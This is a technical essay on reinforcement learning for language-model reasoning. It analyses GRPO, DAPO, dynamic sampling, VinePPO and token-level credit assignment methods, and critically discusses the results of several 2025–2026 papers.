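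Training wastes more prompts as the model improves. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics and found that the share of prompts with only correct responses kept rising, so fewer prompts in each batch contributed to the gradient. In their early runs, the model's probabilities also became concentrated on a few choices, and the responses in some groups were nearly identical. They attributed some of this to PPO's usual clipping limit of 20 per cent, which lets a token with probability 0.01 rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes, whereas a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Raising the upper limit to 28 per cent kept the responses more varied.

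### Resampling and screening

*DAPO* handles uniform groups with dynamic sampling. The trainer discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. Each batch in the experiments had 512 prompts with 16 responses each.

Yu and colleagues added their changes to GRPO one after another and measured the score on AIME 2024 each time:

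| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| plus ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| plus the higher clipping limit | 38 |
| plus a gradual penalty for excessive length | 41 |
| plus equal weight for every token in a batch | 42 |
| plus dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest single gain, eight points, but it was added last and its effect might depend on the earlier changes. Ignoring cut-off responses added six points. These responses would otherwise count as wrong because they have no final answer, even if their reasoning was sound up to that point.

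Dynamic sampling doesn't change the average direction of the update much. The discarded groups would have contributed zero, so a batch of mixed groups has the same expected gradient as an unfiltered batch, scaled up by a common factor. If half of all groups are uniform, the factor is two. Each step includes more mixed groups, which reduces noise, but the trainer has to generate extra responses. Yu and colleagues say the extra sampling hardly lengthened training, because a few very long responses take up most of the generation time anyway and the model needed fewer steps.

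*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a worse result with groups of eight. Accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the run without it, while using more compute. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare. But the filter in *DAPO* keeps or drops each group as a whole, so it cannot remove the correct responses from a mixed group, and the poor result, if real, needs another explanation.

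*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises a better objection to dynamic sampling. With a fixed group size, hard prompts mostly end up among the discarded groups, and dynamic sampling replaces them with easier prompts instead of recovering a signal from them. The paper concludes that this biases training towards problems of middling difficulty. Plain GRPO has the same bias, though, because it keeps the uniform groups but learns nothing from them. The fixed group size causes the bias, and the paper's method varies the number of samples so that prompts with low success rates can still yield a useful signal.

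In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead send most of the samples to prompts of medium difficulty. They prove that the positive advantages in a GRPO group of $G$ answers add up to at most $G/2$, reached when half the answers are right. Such a group also gives the largest update if the right answers all have roughly the same gradient and the wrong answers do too.

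The Pilot-Commit method first samples a few pilot responses to each of many prompts. In the runs with 64 responses per prompt, it screened 384 prompts with 16 responses each. It skipped prompts with a pilot success rate above 75 per cent, postponed those below 12.5 per cent, and sampled 48 more responses to each of 128 prompts from the middle range. If all of a prompt's pilot responses were correct, it permanently removed the prompt from the training set. This seems fairly safe, because in a GRPO run 81 per cent of the prompts that the model had fully solved in one pass through the data stayed solved in the next.

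Kim and colleagues trained four models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and counted how many responses each method generated before it reached a given accuracy. With 64 or 128 responses per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit. DAPO needed 2.3 to 4.0 times as many as Pilot-Commit in the only three settings where it reached the target. With 16 responses per prompt, GRPO needed at most 1.4 times as many as Pilot-Commit, and in two cases almost the same number, because the pilot used half the budget.

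DAPO did badly in this comparison partly because of how Kim and colleagues ran it. Their version always sampled three times as many prompts as it trained on, regardless of how many groups were uniform. On the 14-billion-parameter model, a step took 453 seconds with DAPO, 299 with Pilot-Commit and 248 with GRPO.

Pilot-Commit also does little for the hardest problems. A prompt that the model solves 1 per cent of the time needs at least two successes in 16 pilot responses to pass, which happens about once in 90 screenings. An ordinary group of 64 responses would contain both right and wrong answers 47 per cent of the time. The method relies on the model getting better at such problems by practising on others. Even so, removing the lower threshold made results slightly worse in the tests.

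### The objective behind the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation breaks the rule for baselines because the divisor depends partly on the response's own reward. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives exactly what training then maximizes, assuming 0-or-1 rewards and a plain update on fresh samples.

Take one response and suppose that $S$ of the other $G-1$ responses are correct. If this response is also correct, it gets some advantage $A^+_S$, and if it is wrong, it gets $A^-_S$. The others are independent of it, so we can hold $S$ fixed and average over everything the model might write. The correct responses together have probability $p$ and the wrong ones $1-p$, which gives

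$$A^+_S\, \nabla_\theta\, p + A^-_S\, \nabla_\theta (1-p) = (A^+_S - A^-_S)\, \nabla_\theta\, p$$

Averaging over $S$ leaves a positive number times $\nabla_\theta\, p$. For RLOO, $A^+_S - A^-_S$ is always 1, and the expected gradient is that of $p$ itself. For GRPO with a large group, $\hat p$ is close to $p$, and the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} + \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{d}{dp}\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

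GRPO thus performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the training prompts, while RLOO does so on the average of $p$. Raising the success rate on one problem from 1 to 2 per cent increases GRPO's objective about four times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent on another. Raising it from 98 to 99 per cent has the same effect as raising it from 1 to 2 per cent, because the function's slope is symmetric about $p = 1/2$.

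The same factor multiplies every term in a prompt's update, so it doesn't shift weight between tokens, and the objective's horizon is still the whole response.

The formula for finite groups gives a milder result than the arcsine suggests. The table shows the multiplier on $\nabla_\theta\, p$:

| Model's chance of success | RLOO | GRPO, very large group | GRPO, group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.05 | 3.73 |
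| 0.1 | 1 | 3.33 | 2.85 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.93 |

In a very large group, a problem with a 1 per cent success rate gets five times the weight of one with a 50 per cent success rate. In groups of 16, it gets about twice the weight, because in most of its groups all the answers get the same mark, and no single advantage can exceed $\sqrt{15}$.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the rescaled objective to $p$. They show that other common methods also amount to rescaling $p$. Fine-tuning on the average of the correct samples comes close to maximizing $\log p$, and dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation comes close to maximizing the log-odds. All of these objectives increase with $p$, so they have the same best solution for a single problem, and a model able to solve every problem would reach the same solution under any of them. The best solutions differ when the model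 has to trade success on some problems for success on others, and Davis and Recht expect the best choice of objective then to depend on the task. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it maximizes $p$ itself.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can do serious damage when the outcome is partly random. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to state the probability of random events. PPO, RLOO and a version of GRPO without the division produced well-calibrated models, but standard GRPO produced extremely overconfident ones.

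A small example suggests why. Suppose an event happens 70 per cent of the time, the model's predictions cluster around 0.7, and each prediction is penalised by the square of its distance from the outcome (1 or 0). Raising a prediction by 0.01 reduces the penalty by about 0.006 when the event happens and increases it by about 0.014 when it doesn't. Weighted by 70 and 30 per cent, these changes cancel, as they should. But if all the predictions in a group face the same outcome, dividing by the standard deviation makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong. The upward push comes more than twice as often, so the predictions drift towards 1. For a mathematics problem with a fixed answer, only the model's sampling is random, and the division just reweights the prompts.

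### Where the success rate settles

Mroueh also follows the success rate from round to round when GRPO includes a drift penalty of strength $\beta$. He assumes that the group gives the exact mean and standard deviation, that clipping is off, and that each round finds the best possible policy. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, his recursion for one prompt is

$$\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}$$

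where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success rate. The last term is always positive, so every round ends above the reference model, and so does the value at which the sequence settles. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the success rate goes to 76, 53 and 45 per cent and stays near 45.

This proves that GRPO amplifies success, but only under favourable conditions. At DeepSeek's earlier setting of 0.04, the last term is at least 50, which would take a problem from a 1 per cent success rate to near certainty in one round. Real runs don't improve that fast, so the sampling and the network must be limiting them, not this formula. The formula also uses the intended penalty for whole responses, whereas Tang and Munos showed that GRPO's usual code computes a different gradient. Finally, the result holds only if $p_{\text{ref}}$ is above zero.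 Davis and Recht make the same point about all these methods, which cannot begin to improve on a problem unless someone or something produces a correct answer.

### How good the group's average is

Mroueh takes the group's mean as exact. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, ask how much harm the error in it does. They leave out the division by the standard deviation and rewrite the group's gradient as an average over all pairs of responses, which statisticians call a U-statistic. Each pair contributes

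$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_j)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)\big]$$

With 0-or-1 rewards, a pair of responses contributes to the gradient only if one is right and the other wrong. A group of 16 has 120 pairs, of which 64 contribute if eight responses are right, 15 if one is, and none if all are right or all are wrong. If the two responses in a pair begin with the same words, their gradients for those words cancel exactly, so the pair contributes only from the first word that differs.

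The theory of U-statistics then separates the sources of error. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, refine the earlier result and give the mean squared error of the gradient, for $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each, as

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

The first term exists because the expected update differs between prompts and a batch contains only some of the prompts. The second is the noise from sampling responses, which would remain even if each prompt's true expected reward were known. The third is the added noise from estimating that expected reward from the group.

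Gong and colleagues measured $c_3/c_2$ on five sets of problems and got values between 0.91 and 1.01. Using the group's average therefore increases the sampling noise by a fraction of roughly $1/(G-1)$, or 100 per cent for a group of two, 14 per cent for eight, 7 per cent for 16 and under 2 per cent for 64. This agrees with an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on 500 arithmetic questions, in which the error with groups of eight was close to the error with the true expected reward. With groups of 32 or 64, the two errors were almost indistinguishable.

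So a critic that only predicted each prompt's average reward could hardly improve on a decent-sized group. Zhou and colleagues call GRPO asymptotically optimal, but only among methods whose baseline depends on the prompt alone, which excludes critics that read the partial response. These figures are averages over many prompts. For a problem with a 1 per cent success rate, a group of 16 responses usually gives an estimate of zero.

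The formula also gives a best group size. If the total number of responses is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts, and the error is smallest at

$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

This is about 4 for converting numbers between bases, 18 for GSM8K and 24 for the harder problems used in *DAPO*, based on measurements Gong and colleagues made partway through training. When they let the group size change during training, Qwen3-8B averaged 45.1 per cent on ten mathematics tests, against 44.5 for the best fixed size, 64. That lead is small compared with the irregular variation between fixed sizes, where 32 scored 41.4 and 16 scored 44.2. Zhou and colleagues found the best results on GSM8K at 32, but with five runs per setting, most of the differences were within the noise.

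### At most one bit

A good baseline cannot add information that the reward doesn't contain. The result of a response that succeeds with probability $p$ carries, on average,

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.08 bits at $p = 0.01$. In the second case, a success is worth 6.6 bits but comes once in a hundred tries, and a failure is worth 0.014 bits because everyone expected it. The length of the response doesn't appear in the formula. An entire *DAPO* batch of 8,192 responses tells the trainer at most 8,192 bits about right and wrong, which is one kilobyte, though the responses may contain tens of millions of tokens.

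Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues that models learn far less per token from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and once the model predicts text well, each new token still provides about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning on long reasoning, the model may write over 10,000 tokens before a right-or-wrong mark gives it one bit, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take a million tokens, it learns a millionth of a bit per token.

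Ord guesses that reasoning models improved so much despite this scarcity because it limits the breadth of what they learn more than the depth. Pretraining teaches a model about thousands of subjects that nobody specifically targeted, while reinforcement learning can make it much better in the few areas developers choose to train. If he is right, high scores in those areas will be weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than they used to be.

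He treats the numbers as upper limits, and a model may learn less than the limit in either kind of training. Partial credit, such as scores for single steps, could raise the limit for reinforcement learning. Bits also differ in value. Knowing whether a proof works is nearly always useful, but much of what pretraining teaches is the exact wording of hastily written web comments.

### What repetition can recover

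A single bit marking a 10,000-token response right or wrong is not enough to identify which tokens helped. But the same weights produce all the responses in training, so the updates from many responses can together favor the tokens that tend to help.

In the earlier example, eight responses were hardly enough to tell the useful word "check" from a filler word. Over 8,192 independent responses, the filler's average would have a standard error of about 0.005, far below the 0.2 effect of "check". If checking helps on most problems, the evidence from all of them adds up in the same weights, and one large batch is enough to distinguish it from the filler.

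*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes a similar argument about whole chains of reasoning. Let $c$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning, and let $q_{\text{sound}}$ and $q_{\text{flawed}}$ be the chances of a right answer after sound and flawed reasoning. For a large group with reward standard deviation $\sigma$, the average GRPO advantage of a soundly reasoned response is

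$$\frac{q_{\text{sound}} - \big(c\, q_{\text{sound}} + (1-c)\, q_{\text{flawed}}\big)}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-c)(q_{\text{sound}} - q_{\text{flawed}})}{\sigma}$$

If a fifth of the responses use sound reasoning, and sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and flawed reasoning 30 per cent, the responses with sound reasoning have an average GRPO advantage of about +0.97. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though the checker grades only the answers.

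How strongly training favours sound reasoning depends on how much more often it reaches the right answer than unsound reasoning does. The paper assumes that pretraining has given the model enough logic for sound reasoning to succeed more often. On a multiple-choice question where guessing works nearly as well, training favours sound reasoning only weakly. If a shortcut gives the right answer more often than sound reasoning, training will favour the shortcut.

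When success is rare, it takes many more responses to detect that an opening helps. If an opening raises the chance of success from 60 to 80 per cent, its estimated benefit is two standard errors above zero after 16 responses that contain it. An opening that raises the chance from 1 to 1.5 per cent needs about 2,400 responses to reach the same threshold.

Ord's ceiling still applies, because averaging makes good use of the available bits but cannot create more. But choosing among approaches the model already uses may take few bits. Picking the best of a thousand takes only about ten bits in principle, whereas learning the facts of an unfamiliar subject takes far more. This fits Ord's guess about depth and breadth, and DeepSeek's finding that training made right answers more frequent without making more problems solvable.

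Scarce feedback can look like a short objective horizon, because in both cases the early part of a long response may fail to improve. More samples help only if the cause is scarce feedback. Suppose the first sentence of a 10,000-token solution raises the chance of success from 1 to 1.5 per cent. With one undiscounted reward at the end, the objective includes that half a percentage point in full, so the expected gradient favours the sentence. Even if 85 per cent of the groups on such a problem provide no learning signal, enough responses will reveal the effect. If the objective counted only rewards that arrive within the next 1,000 tokens, the sentence would get no credit for the right answer, however many responses were sampled.

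## Measuring the value of single steps

Averaging over thousands of responses can show which steps tend to help, but a trainer can also measure a single step directly. It cuts a response off just before the step, has the model finish it several times, and counts how often the answer is right. Then it does the same from just after the step. If the success rate rises from 40 to 70 per cent, the step was worth 0.3.

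*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this idea. The name comes from the "vine" variant of an older algorithm, which needed a simulator that could return to any earlier state. Few simulators can do that, but with a language model it only requires feeding the partial text back in.

### Restarting partway through

The method samples eight responses to each question and splits each response into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation. From the start of every step, the current model writes $K$ continuations, normally nine, and the mean of their rewards estimates the value of the text so far:

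$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

A step that takes the text from $s$ to $s'$ gets the advantage $\hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$, which all its tokens share. For the last step, the actual reward replaces $\hat V(s')$. The continuations only estimate values, and the gradient comes from the original eight responses. Since the estimates are correct on average for any $K$, the expected gradient is still that of the final reward. So VinePPO has the same objective as RLOO, over the same horizon.

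In one of the published examples, the problem is to find $g(4)$, given that $f(x) = 2x-3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5-4x$. The model started to compute $f(4)$ instead of solving $f(x) = 4$ for $x$. That step got an advantage of −0.6, and every later step got 0 because the model already had no chance of reaching the correct answer. RLOO would have given every step the same negative advantage.

In another example, two harmless steps in adding fractions got −0.3 and +0.4. Some of that is probably noise. The value estimate between the two steps is added in the first difference and subtracted in the second, so one unlucky set of nine continuations would lower the first and raise the second. The standard deviation of such an estimate can be as high as 0.17.

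Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and MATH, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens and a reward of 1 or 0. They ran PPO with $\lambda = 1$, the best value in their search, and reused all of PPO's settings for VinePPO. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. It also had higher test accuracy at any given training accuracy.

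The extra continuations made each training step slower, but fewer steps were needed. These are the figures for MATH:

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per step, PPO | 80 | 312 |
| Seconds per step, VinePPO | 380 | 583 |
| Steps to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times fewer | 2.8 times fewer |
| Time to match PPO's best accuracy | 3.0 times less | 1.5 times less |

For the smaller model, the average step times would imply a saving closer to 1.9 times. VinePPO also saves memory because it doesn't need a critic, which took up 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

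The comparison with GRPO and RLOO is harder to interpret. Kazemnejad and colleagues gave both methods a drift penalty thirty times stronger than PPO's, after tuning it to keep training stable, and this may have reduced their performance. The published timings cover only PPO and VinePPO, but GRPO and RLOO steps should take less compute than steps of either method because they need neither a critic nor extra continuations.

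The amount of text the method must generate also limits it to fairly short responses. For a response of ten equal steps, nine continuations from the start of each step total about 50 times the length of the response. For a response ten times as long, with steps of the same size, they would total about 450 times its length.

### How far the critic was off

To check PPO's critic, Kazemnejad and colleagues had the 7B model complete the response 256 times from each step and treated the average reward as the true value. On MATH, they counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of that value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65 per cent during training, while VinePPO's estimates were correct 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The critic often rated hopeless positions as promising and vice versa. Its errors grew towards the end of a response, perhaps because later text is more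 varied and less like what it had memorized. VinePPO's errors shrank towards the end because the outcome is more settled by then.

They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did hardly better than chance. Yet the critic scored well on the usual summary measure, explaining 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in values. A critic can therefore track which texts are going well overall and still be nearly useless for choosing between two continuations of one text.

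VinePPO most likely outperformed PPO because of lower noise, not because PPO's critic picked the wrong steps. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic is only a baseline, so its poor ranking of next steps doesn't affect the advantage of the step being judged. Before clipping and repeated updates, the two methods had the same expected gradient in these runs.

How much lower can be worked out for the word "check", which raises the chance of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.8. Among responses that contain it, the shared advantage has a standard deviation of 0.40. The difference between two averages of nine continuations has a standard deviation of

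$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{9} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{9}} \approx 0.21$$

That halves the noise but requires 18 continuations. Restarting is a poor choice for an opening word, because 18 ordinary responses, nine with "check" and nine with "skip", would measure the same 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.11. It is more useful deep inside a response, where no other response in the group shares the exact text so far.

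### What a shared advantage does where responses part

Ordinary groups contain a few restarts because some responses happen to begin with the same words. These responses have identical gradients for the shared words, so the net update to those words is weighted by the sum of the responses' advantages.

When every response in a group opens with the same words, the gradient terms for those words cancel, because the centred advantages sum to zero. This is reasonable, since the group contains no evidence about whether a different opening would be better.

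Now take six responses to one prompt. Three begin with opening A and three with opening B, and the group's mean reward is 0.5.

| Opening | Rewards | Centred advantages | Net weight on the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 | +0.5 |
| B | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | −0.5 |

The third response with opening A failed, and on its own it would make A less likely. The other two succeeded, so the net weight on A is +0.5, which is three times the difference between A's average reward, 2/3, and the group's, 1/2. VinePPO would estimate the value of choosing A in the same way, by subtracting the average reward before the choice from the average after it. Once the responses diverge, each one's remaining tokens get only its own +0.5 or −0.5.

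Six responses are very few for comparing the two openings. Their average rewards differ by 1/3, but the difference would have a standard error of about 0.4 even if the openings were equally good.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove the general result for GRPO with one update per batch and equal weight for every token. Under these assumptions, GRPO's loss equals that of a method that scores each token with the average reward of all responses in the group that share the text up to and including that token. GRPO's single score per response is therefore equivalent to a set of step scores wherever responses overlap.

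The paper's title is stronger than the overlap between responses usually justifies. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Only 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses had no shared opening, and every group of 36 had one, but a single shared first token is enough to count. The share of tokens within shared openings rose steeply as accuracy leveled off, presumably because the model's answers became more alike.

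Long responses rarely have a long opening in common. If, for example, two responses agree on each next token with probability 0.9, they share nine tokens on average before they differ, and the chance that they share the first 50 is about 0.5%. Once they differ by one word, GRPO treats everything afterwards as separate, even if both make the same argument. Some methods create overlap deliberately. TreeRL, which Sullivan and Koller mention, branches responses at tokens where the model is uncertain and uses the resulting tree to score each stretch of text.

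### When lengths enter the weights

The cancellation fails in standard GRPO because the method divides each response's loss by its length. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) puts ten recent methods into one formula and shows that the gradient from a shared opening is scaled by the weighted sum $\sum_i \omega_i A_i$ over the responses that contain it. Dividing by length makes the weights $\omega_i$ unequal.

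Suppose the right answers among the six responses are 300 tokens long and the wrong ones 100. The net weight on A becomes

$$\frac{0.5}{300} + \frac{0.5}{300} - \frac{0.5}{100} \approx -0.0017$$

and on B it is about −0.0083. Both openings go down, although A goes down less, so the model may still shift towards A. Any words that come before the choice and open all six responses get −0.01 per token, where they used to get zero. The model learns to avoid a phrase that had nothing to do with the outcome, only because the failures were brief. If the right answers were the short ones, the same phrase would get a positive push. Fontana and colleagues expect this to favour shorter output in general, because short successful responses dominate the first tokens. DAPO and Dr. GRPO weight all tokens in a group equally and avoid the problem.

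### Is it a defect to count an opening three times?

Sullivan and Koller see a different flaw in GRPO's loss, which counts the average advantage of a shared opening once for every response that begins with it. They argue that a positive advantage makes the model settle on that opening too quickly and stop exploring, while a negative one may make it lose a good response. In their example, three of six responses begin with the same tokens and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three each earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.33 for responses with the shared opening and 0.42 for the whole group, so GRPO makes the opening less likely and counts the penalty three times, even though the best response in the group starts with it.

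This looks to me more like the estimator working correctly. Judging by the group, that opening does lead to lower rewards on average, and the tokens after the fork, where the best response diverges from the others, still get a large positive advantage. The number of responses that share an opening should also affect the estimate. An opening that the model chooses more often should appear in more responses, which is how an average over samples weights each choice by its probability.

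Their correction, λ-GRPO (its lambda has nothing to do with PPO's), divides each token's loss by the number of responses that share the text up to that token. This changes what training maximizes, as a filler word can show. Suppose that after "check" the model writes "so" 90 per cent of the time and "well" 10 per cent, with no effect on the answer, and that both inherit the offset of +0.2 from the good opening. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the log-odds of "so" is 0.1 when the model writes "so" and −0.9 when it writes "well". Ordinary sampling weights the two cases by how often they occur:

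$$0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.2 \times (-0.9) = 0$$

Counting each opening once removes the first factor from both terms:

$$0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times (-0.9) = -0.16$$

So λ-GRPO lowers the probability of the common word and raises that of the rare one, even though the choice between them doesn't matter. After a bad opening, where the offset is negative, it does the opposite. In effect, it favors variety where the model is doing well and uniformity where it is doing badly. Favoring variety may be useful, but it isn't part of the expected reward.

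Sullivan and Koller trained two small models with groups of six, with and without a drift penalty. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics tests, in per cent:

| | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, no penalty | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B, penalty | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 1B, no penalty | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama 1B, penalty | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

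All four λ-GRPO runs reached a higher peak on the validation questions than GRPO, and on average they took less than half as many steps to get there. The largest gain in the table is in a setting where GRPO made the model worse than before training. Two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 problems. Going by the published error bars, the first Qwen gain is a little over two standard errors and the second is about one. I'd want to see the result on a larger model before believing much of it, and Sullivan and Koller name model size as a limitation.

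### The noise from every other token

Where responses don't overlap, each token carries the full noise of its response. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, state the problem by splitting a response's advantage into contributions from its tokens, $A = \sum_\tau a_\tau$. The update for token $t$ is then

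$$A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) = \Big(a_t + \sum_{\tau \neq t} a_\tau\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

The first term in the bracket is the token's own contribution. The second contains the contributions of every other token in the response and is far larger than the first when the response is long.

The per-token advantages from earlier exactly fit Li and colleagues' description of the contributions, which they treat as hypothetical, if the baseline is the prompt's true expected reward. Each advantage is the change in expected reward that a token causes, and the changes add up to the final reward minus the expected reward at the start. Each change averages zero given the text before it, so changes at different positions are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the reward.

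If the model solves a problem half the time, the reward has a variance of 0.25. Spread over 1,000 tokens, this averages 0.00025 per token, a standard deviation of about 0.016, while the shared advantage that multiplies each token's gradient has a standard deviation of 0.5. Reducing the noise in the average to the size of a typical token's effect would take about a thousand responses containing that token in the same context.

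The other tokens' contributions still cancel on average, but averaging them out takes more samples. An accurate critic with $\lambda = 1$ removes the contributions of earlier tokens, since $\hat V(s_t)$ already includes them, but later tokens still add noise. VinePPO removes both, though it adds a smaller amount of sampling noise of its own.

The advantage of a typical token is also a poor guide to the advantages of the tokens that matter. In the responses Kazemnejad and colleagues examined, most steps had an advantage at or near zero, and a few had large ones. Detecting an advantage of 0.3 takes far fewer repetitions than detecting one of 0.016.

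### Two directions in the gradient

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a workshop paper from June, claim that equal credit also narrows the gradient. They trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K with groups of two, four and eight. Every 50 steps they stacked the responses' gradient contributions for selected layers into a matrix, one row per response, and computed its effective rank from the singular values $\sigma_i$:

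$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

This measures roughly how many independent directions the rows cover. Eight unrelated rows of equal size give 8, and eight copies of one row give 1. The result was about 2 for all three group sizes. Mishra and colleagues conclude that extra responses only refine the same two directions, and they attribute the collapse to the shared advantage.

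Groups this small provide little evidence of a collapse in rank. The reported maximum rank is 2, 3 and 7 for groups of two, four and eight responses, so groups of two could not show a collapse, and groups of four allowed only one more direction. Only the groups of eight are informative, and even in these, unequal advantages lower the effective rank. If one response out of eight is wrong, its advantage is −7/8 and the others get +1/8 each, which gives an effective rank of 3.5 even when the eight gradients are equally large and completely unrelated. GSM8K is easy enough that such groups are probably common.

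The experiment also did not include a method that scores tokens separately, so it cannot show that equal credit is the cause. The cause may instead be that responses to the same grade-school problem have similar gradients. In the same runs, the model still learned faster with larger groups. Each prompt contributes the sum of the rows to the update. This sum is a single direction whatever the rank, and more responses make that direction more accurate.

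### Shifting credit between tokens

Several methods from 2026 change only how the advantage is spread within a response, not the reward or the group. Li and colleagues give more of the advantage to tokens on which the model's answer depends. The thorough version of their method, OAR-P, replaces one reasoning token at a time with a blank, keeps the rest of the response fixed, and measures how much the model's probabilities for the final answer change. Another version, OAR-G, needs less compute because it approximates all these tests with one backward pass. The method then reduces the credit of tokens that score below a threshold, increases it for those above, and rescales to keep the total the same.

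The experiments trained three Qwen2.5 models with groups of eight responses, each up to 1,024 tokens long. The averages below are percentages. For the two larger models, they combine single-attempt accuracy with the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is right.

| Weights on tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
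| By the model's uncertainty | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

The random weights are a good control because they are independent of the content and therefore scale the expected gradient without changing its direction. Accuracy barely changed with them, so the gain of about two points seems to come from the choice of tokens. The gain depends on careful settings. On MATH500, GRPO scored 75.8, while OAR-G scored 78.1 with a threshold of 0.3 and 74.2 with 0.7. A version that only boosted tokens became unstable and ended at 61.3. The update phase took 4.2 times as long per token with OAR-P and 1.4 times as long with OAR-G.

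Because OAR keeps the later text fixed, its score mostly leaves out the effect a token has through the tokens after it, which the per-token advantage would include. For example, once a response has written out its check, blanking the word "check" may hardly change the answer, even though that word led the model to write the check. Li and colleagues partly tested for this. They swapped single tokens for the model's second choice, let it rewrite everything that followed, and noted which swaps turned a right answer into a wrong one. Both versions of OAR identified these tokens more reliably than the model's uncertainty did.

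He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, also measure sensitivity, but they take credit away from the most sensitive tokens. Their method, CSCR, runs the finished response through the model twice more. In one pass, the prompt says that a verifier found the solution correct and that it is brilliant. In the other, the prompt says that it is wrong and terrible. A token's sensitivity is the larger of the two resulting changes in its log-probability.

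He and colleagues tested whether praise and condemnation move tokens in opposite directions, in which case the shifts could be used directly as credit for single tokens. In 400 responses to 100 questions, most tokens hardly moved, and between 91 and 96 per cent of those that moved under both prompts moved the same way. The large shifts fell on words such as "Wait", "But" and "Therefore", while digits and operators hardly moved. They concluded that the direction of a shift is a poor guide to whether a token helped, and that its size mainly marks wording that could easily have been different. CSCR therefore lowers the credit of tokens with large shifts and rescales the rest, so that each response keeps the total credit and sign that GRPO gave it.

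OAR measures how much the answer depends on a token, while CSCR measures how much a token depends on an opinion about the answer, but both should end up giving more credit to the mathematics and less to the connecting words. He et al. report that CSCR consistently beat GRPO on long mathematical reasoning with the same number of updates, and that stronger reductions made training unstable. "Wait" may not deserve less credit, since in a reasoning model it can start a correction.

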